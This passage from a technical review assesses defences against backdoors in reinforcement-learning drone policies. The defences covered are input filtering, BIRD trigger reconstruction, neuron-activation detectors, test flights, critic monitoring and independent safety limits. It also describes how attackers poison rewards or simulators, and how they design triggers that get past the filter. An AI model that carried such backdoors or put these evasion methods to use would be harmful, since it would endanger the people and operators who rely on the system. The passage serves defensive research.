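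A team could check its simulator by feeding recorded states and commands into a second simulator from another source and comparing the movements. Daze sometimes moves the robot at random instead of carrying out the command, so the movements would differ. They would also differ wherever the team had added random disturbances of its own, unless it had logged them. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the team can read, but warn that reading the code can fail to reveal tampering. An auditor looking for Daze in the data alone would have to connect the trigger, the target action and the random movements, which Rathbun and colleagues expect to be difficult without many false alarms.

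### Filtering the observations

Someone who downloads a finished policy has no training rewards to check. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence for such a user who lacks the resources to train a new policy. It filters the policy's inputs to remove whatever does not occur in normal operation, but does not determine whether the policy has a backdoor.

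In one test, on the game Boxing, the policy read 32 numbers from the game's memory, one of which was always zero in clean games. The trigger set that number to 255. A filter trained on clean games can learn that the number never varies and reset it to zero before the policy reads it.

The general method works in the same way for combinations of numbers. The user runs the policy where no trigger can appear, collects $n$ observations, and finds the $d$ directions in which they vary most, $\hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_d$. The filter keeps only the part of each observation that lies along these directions:

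$$s \;\mapsto\; \sum_{i=1}^{d} \hat u_i \hat u_i^\top s .$$

Bharti and colleagues proved that, with enough clean observations, the filtered policy's return in the presence of triggers falls short of the best possible return by at most

$$\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i} \;+\; \varepsilon .$$

The first term comes from discarding real information. Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance of normal observations along a discarded direction, and $L$ measures how sharply the policy's choices change with the observation. The second term, $\varepsilon$, comes from having only a sample of observations and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

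The guarantee is strong if normal observations do not vary in the discarded directions, since the first term is then zero. It weakens quickly as that variation increases. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ no policy can return more than 100. If $L$ is 1, a discarded variance of only 0.0001 makes the first term 100, so the guarantee is uninformative. The proof also assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions.

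The two test policies, for Boxing and Breakout, had backdoors planted by poisoning. With enough clean observations, the filtered policies scored about as well with the trigger present as the unfiltered ones did without it. A Breakout observation has 28,224 pixel values, and the filter worked best when it kept about 20,000 directions. Keeping fewer removed information the policy needed, while keeping more let the trigger through.

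Filtering an observation of $D$ numbers takes about $D^2$ multiplications, which is roughly 800 million for Breakout but only 961 for the 31 numbers that Swift's policy receives, so the filter would be fast enough for a drone like Swift. But it might remove little, because those numbers probably all vary in normal flight. An attacker could still use an unusual combination of ordinary values as the trigger.

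### Reconstructing the trigger

Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD*, try to work out what the trigger looks like. They start from the fact that a backdoor planted with false rewards also affects the value network, which learns to expect a high return when the trigger is present. The defender therefore searches for a change $\Delta$ to the observations that raises the expected return as much as possible:

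$$\max_{\Delta}\; \sum_s \rho(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q(s+\Delta, a),$$

where $\rho(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$. The search favours small, compact patches, because attackers tend to use them.

The defender then runs the policy in a clean environment with and without the patch, and compares the true returns:

$$\varphi = \frac{\text{return with patch} - \text{return without patch}}{\text{largest possible difference in return}} .$$

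The patch should improve a clean policy's return or leave it unchanged, because the value network learned from true rewards. If the policy is corrupted, the patch should trigger the backdoor and sharply reduce the return. BIRD reports a backdoor if $\varphi$ is −0.9 or lower. For example, if the return drops from 600 to 30 and the largest possible difference is 600, $\varphi$ is −570/600, or −0.95.

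Removing the backdoor is harder because the reconstructed patch rarely matches the real trigger exactly. When Chen and colleagues only retrained the policy to ignore the patch, the real trigger often still worked. However, the patch and the real trigger activated many of the same neurons. BIRD therefore resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the patch, then retrains the whole policy on true rewards with the patch present. A penalty keeps the policy's behaviour in clean states close to what it was. In a team combat game with the real trigger present, the retrained agents won 90.7% of games, compared with 6.7% without the reset.

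They also compared BIRD with the filter and with ordinary further training in the clean game. The table gives average scores for policies with TrojDRL backdoors.

| Game | Trigger | No defence | Further training | Filter | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | absent | 298 | 317 | 142 | 320 |
| Breakout | present | 8 | 11 | 140 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | absent | 610 | 614 | 238 | 529 |
| Space Invaders | present | 19 | 21 | 325 | 543 |
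| Q\*bert | absent | 13,488 | 13,151 | 4,941 | 13,389 |
| Q\*bert | present | 150 | 173 | 6,180 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | absent | 1,719 | 1,785 | 932 | 1,741 |
| Seaquest | present | 146 | 159 | 853 | 1,686 |

Further training left the backdoors almost intact, which matters for drone teams that start new networks from old ones. Bharti and colleagues' filter did far worse than in their own Breakout test, and roughly halved the score even when there was no trigger. Chen and colleagues suspect that the filter distorted clean images.

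In some tasks, BIRD was better at removing backdoors than at recognising them. For each of nine attack scenarios, Chen and colleagues trained five corrupted and five clean policies. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of corrupted policies caught with the share of flagged policies that were in fact corrupted. BIRD scored 1.0 on one version of the combat game and 0.91 on Q\*bert, but only 0.67 on a contest between two simulated humanoids, the same score a method would get by calling all ten policies corrupted.

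The attacks in these tests also suited the method. SleeperNets makes the target action worth only 1 in a triggered state, however valuable the state would normally be, so a search for high values might miss its trigger. A backdoor that does less damage might also not reach the −0.9 threshold. The backdoor planted in Hopper through rewards alone cut the return by 82%, which would give a $\varphi$ of around −0.82 if the normal return roughly equals the largest possible difference. If false rewards have changed the whole policy, there is no trigger to find. BIRD also needs the value network, which a supplier might leave out or replace with a clean one.

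*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding triggers that consist of another agent's movements. For a drone, this might be an unusual manoeuvre by a nearby aircraft. The method trains an opponent that earns reward when the agent under test loses reward. The opponent makes a series of moves, then stays still for 50 steps while the tester checks whether the agent under test collapses. Guo and colleagues repeat the search from different starting conditions because a trigger may work in only some of them. They report that the method distinguished all corrupted agents from clean ones in simulated two-player contests. The method needs no access to the value network, but the tester must be able to run many contests.

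### Watching the network's neurons

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) describes a trigger that got past the Breakout filter by looking like part of the game. The trigger was a tile missing from the wall where the rules make a gap practically impossible. Gaps are common elsewhere in the wall, so the filter kept the trigger, and the agent's score did not recover.

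In one experiment, researchers looked for signs of a trigger inside the policy network. The agent had to cross a small grid without stepping into lava, and the trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares. Both the corrupted agent and a clean one succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger, so ordinary tests would not have told them apart.

The detector records how strongly 64 neurons respond during 10,000 clean episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron. In the best version, the range excludes the lowest 2% and highest 2% of responses. During later episodes, the detector counts the responses that fall outside these ranges and raises an alarm if there are too many. It caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without it.

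This was the best of 720 combinations of settings. A defender who had never seen the trigger would not know which combination to choose and could expect a somewhat worse result. Even a false alarm rate of 3% is high if attacks are rare. If one flight in 10,000 contained a trigger, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for each real one. That many false alarms might be acceptable if an alarm only made the drone slow down, but not if it forced a landing.

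If false rewards had corrupted a policy throughout, the detector would not flag it, because the supposedly clean episodes would contain the harmful behaviour and the detector would learn it as normal.

### Triggers designed for the defence

An attacker who knows which defence the user has chosen can design the trigger around it. The filter can leave a large remnant of a trigger in the image. Rathbun and colleagues ran the filter themselves and trained the policy to respond to this remnant. After deployment, the attacker shows the original trigger, and the filter turns it into the pattern that the policy recognises.

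They tested this on Q\*bert with Adversarial Inception. Against an ordinary trigger, the filter reduced the attack success rate to 18% while the agent kept playing well. Against the adapted trigger, every setting of the filter either let the attack succeed or left the agent unable to play. The paper concludes that BIRD has similar shortcomings, but it reports an experiment only on the filter. Chen and colleagues, who developed BIRD, tried two adapted attacks on it and neither defeated it, but they may not have tested their own defence as hard as an outside attacker would.

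Many of these methods need clean data. The filter and the neuron detector learn what is normal from episodes without triggers, and BIRD compares returns in a clean environment. Rathbun and colleagues point out that the victim of a malicious simulator has no clean environment. Real flights could provide one. Bharti and colleagues suggest test-driving a downloaded car policy in an enclosed facility for a few days, and a netted hall might serve the same purpose for a drone. But the neuron detector used 10,000 clean episodes, and flying that many at five minutes each would take 833 hours.

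Several newer methods defend the agent while it is acting, among them *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), which uses Monte Carlo planning, *BehaviorGuard* (2026) and *PolicyGuard* (2026).

### What test flights can show

Test flights can reveal a dangerous policy even if nobody knows why it is dangerous. If a policy fails on a share $p$ of flights, the chance that $n$ independent flights all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

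$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 flights without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. With one failure, it would be about 0.16%. At five minutes each, these flights take 250 hours, and the team has to repeat them if it retrains the policy. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about one failure a day in a fleet that makes 1,000 flights a day.

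The bound holds only for the conditions of the test. Let $q$ be the share of flights in which a trigger appears, and let $f_{\text{trigger}}$ and $f_{\text{normal}}$ be the failure rates with and without it. The overall failure rate is

$$p = q\, f_{\text{trigger}} + (1-q)\, f_{\text{normal}} .$$

If no test flight contains the trigger, $q$ is zero and the first term disappears. The tests then provide no information about $f_{\text{trigger}}$, which could be 100%. Making 30,000 flights instead of 3,000 would tighten the bound on normal failures to 0.01% but would not change this. In Bharti and colleagues' formal definition, a backdoored policy acts exactly like the best policy in every state that normal operation can reach, so the two cannot be distinguished by any number of clean tests.

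A trigger that sometimes occurs by chance is a little easier to find. If it appears in one flight in 100,000, the chance of meeting it at least once in 3,000 flights is about 3%. Testers can improve the odds by varying the lighting, the objects in view and the behaviour of other aircraft, but they can't try every combination.

### Watching the value estimates in flight

A drone in service can also monitor itself. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) detect false satellite positions using the critic, the network that estimates Q-values during training. Their simulated drone flies to a goal while avoiding a moving obstacle. Its reward is mostly a penalty for distance from the goal, so on a normal flight the critic's estimate starts low and rises towards zero as the drone approaches.

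After 100 seconds, the attacker shifts the drone's estimated position towards a false one over 50 time steps to avoid a sudden jump. The critic's estimate then stays low instead of rising. The detector assigns a probability to each possible length of time since the pattern of estimates last changed. A new estimate that fits the recent ones makes a longer time more probable, and one that doesn't fit makes a shorter time more probable. The detector raises an alarm when the most probable time is short.

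In 20 test episodes, the detector's accuracy was close to perfect, and it had fewer false alarms and missed attacks than three other detectors. But the test was small. Even if the detector had made no mistakes in 20 independent episodes, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be 14%. All the attacks also began at the same time and pulled the position estimate towards the same point.

Estimates of future return can reveal harm that immediate rewards hide. Bharti and colleagues give an example in which a single triggered action earns 1 where the correct action earns 0, but loses later rewards worth 99 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. A monitor that tracked only the immediate reward would record the triggered action as an improvement.

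Panda and Guo trained their critic on true rewards, however, and a critic trained on corrupted rewards may assign a high value to the behaviour the attacker wants. In the two-route example with a bonus on the detour, the critic predicts a return of 10.5 from the detour. The drone flies the detour as expected, so there is no sudden change to detect.

Whether Panda and Guo's detector would catch a backdoor probably depends on how the attacker set the rewards. SleeperNets trains the critic to value a triggered state at about 1, so in a state normally worth 70 the estimate might drop sharply when the trigger appears. Adversarial Inception trains the critic to expect the same future from the target action as from a good one, so the estimate might hardly change until the drone is heading for a wall. Nobody appears to have tested the detector against either attack. A drone like Swift, which carries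 only its policy network, would also need to carry the critic to use the detector.

### Limits that do not depend on the policy

Engineers can limit the harm a policy does without knowing whether anyone has corrupted it. A separate, simple program can keep the drone inside a permitted area, cap its speed and maintain a minimum distance from people, buildings and other aircraft. If a command would break one of these limits, the program overrides it.

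The program has to act early enough for the drone to stop. At speed $v$, with a reaction time $t$ and a braking deceleration $a$, the drone needs a distance of

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} .$$

A drone flying at 10 metres a second needs 12 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.2 seconds and decelerates at 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres a second it needs 44 metres, so a speed cap makes the other limits much easier to enforce. Two drones flying straight at each other at 10 metres a second must be at least 24 metres apart when they start to react.

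The limits work the same way whether the bad command comes from poisoned rewards, a badly designed reward or a strong gust, but they depend on knowing the drone's true position. If the program gets that position from the same satellite receiver as the policy, an attacker who shifts the reading by 30 metres also shifts the boundary by 30 metres. The program therefore needs at least one sensor the attacker is unlikely to control, such as a rangefinder that measures the distance to obstacles directly.

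A corrupted policy can still do harm within the limits. The delivery drone that always passes over the same courtyard breaks no speed or separation limit and stays inside the permitted area. A policy could also make a drone waste its battery or repeatedly fly up to the boundary so that the program stops the mission.

Each override leaves a record that investigators can use. If a drone that normally needs one override in 100 flights suddenly needs ten, its operators have good reason to ground it. They would still have to examine the training data to find out whether poisoned rewards were the cause.
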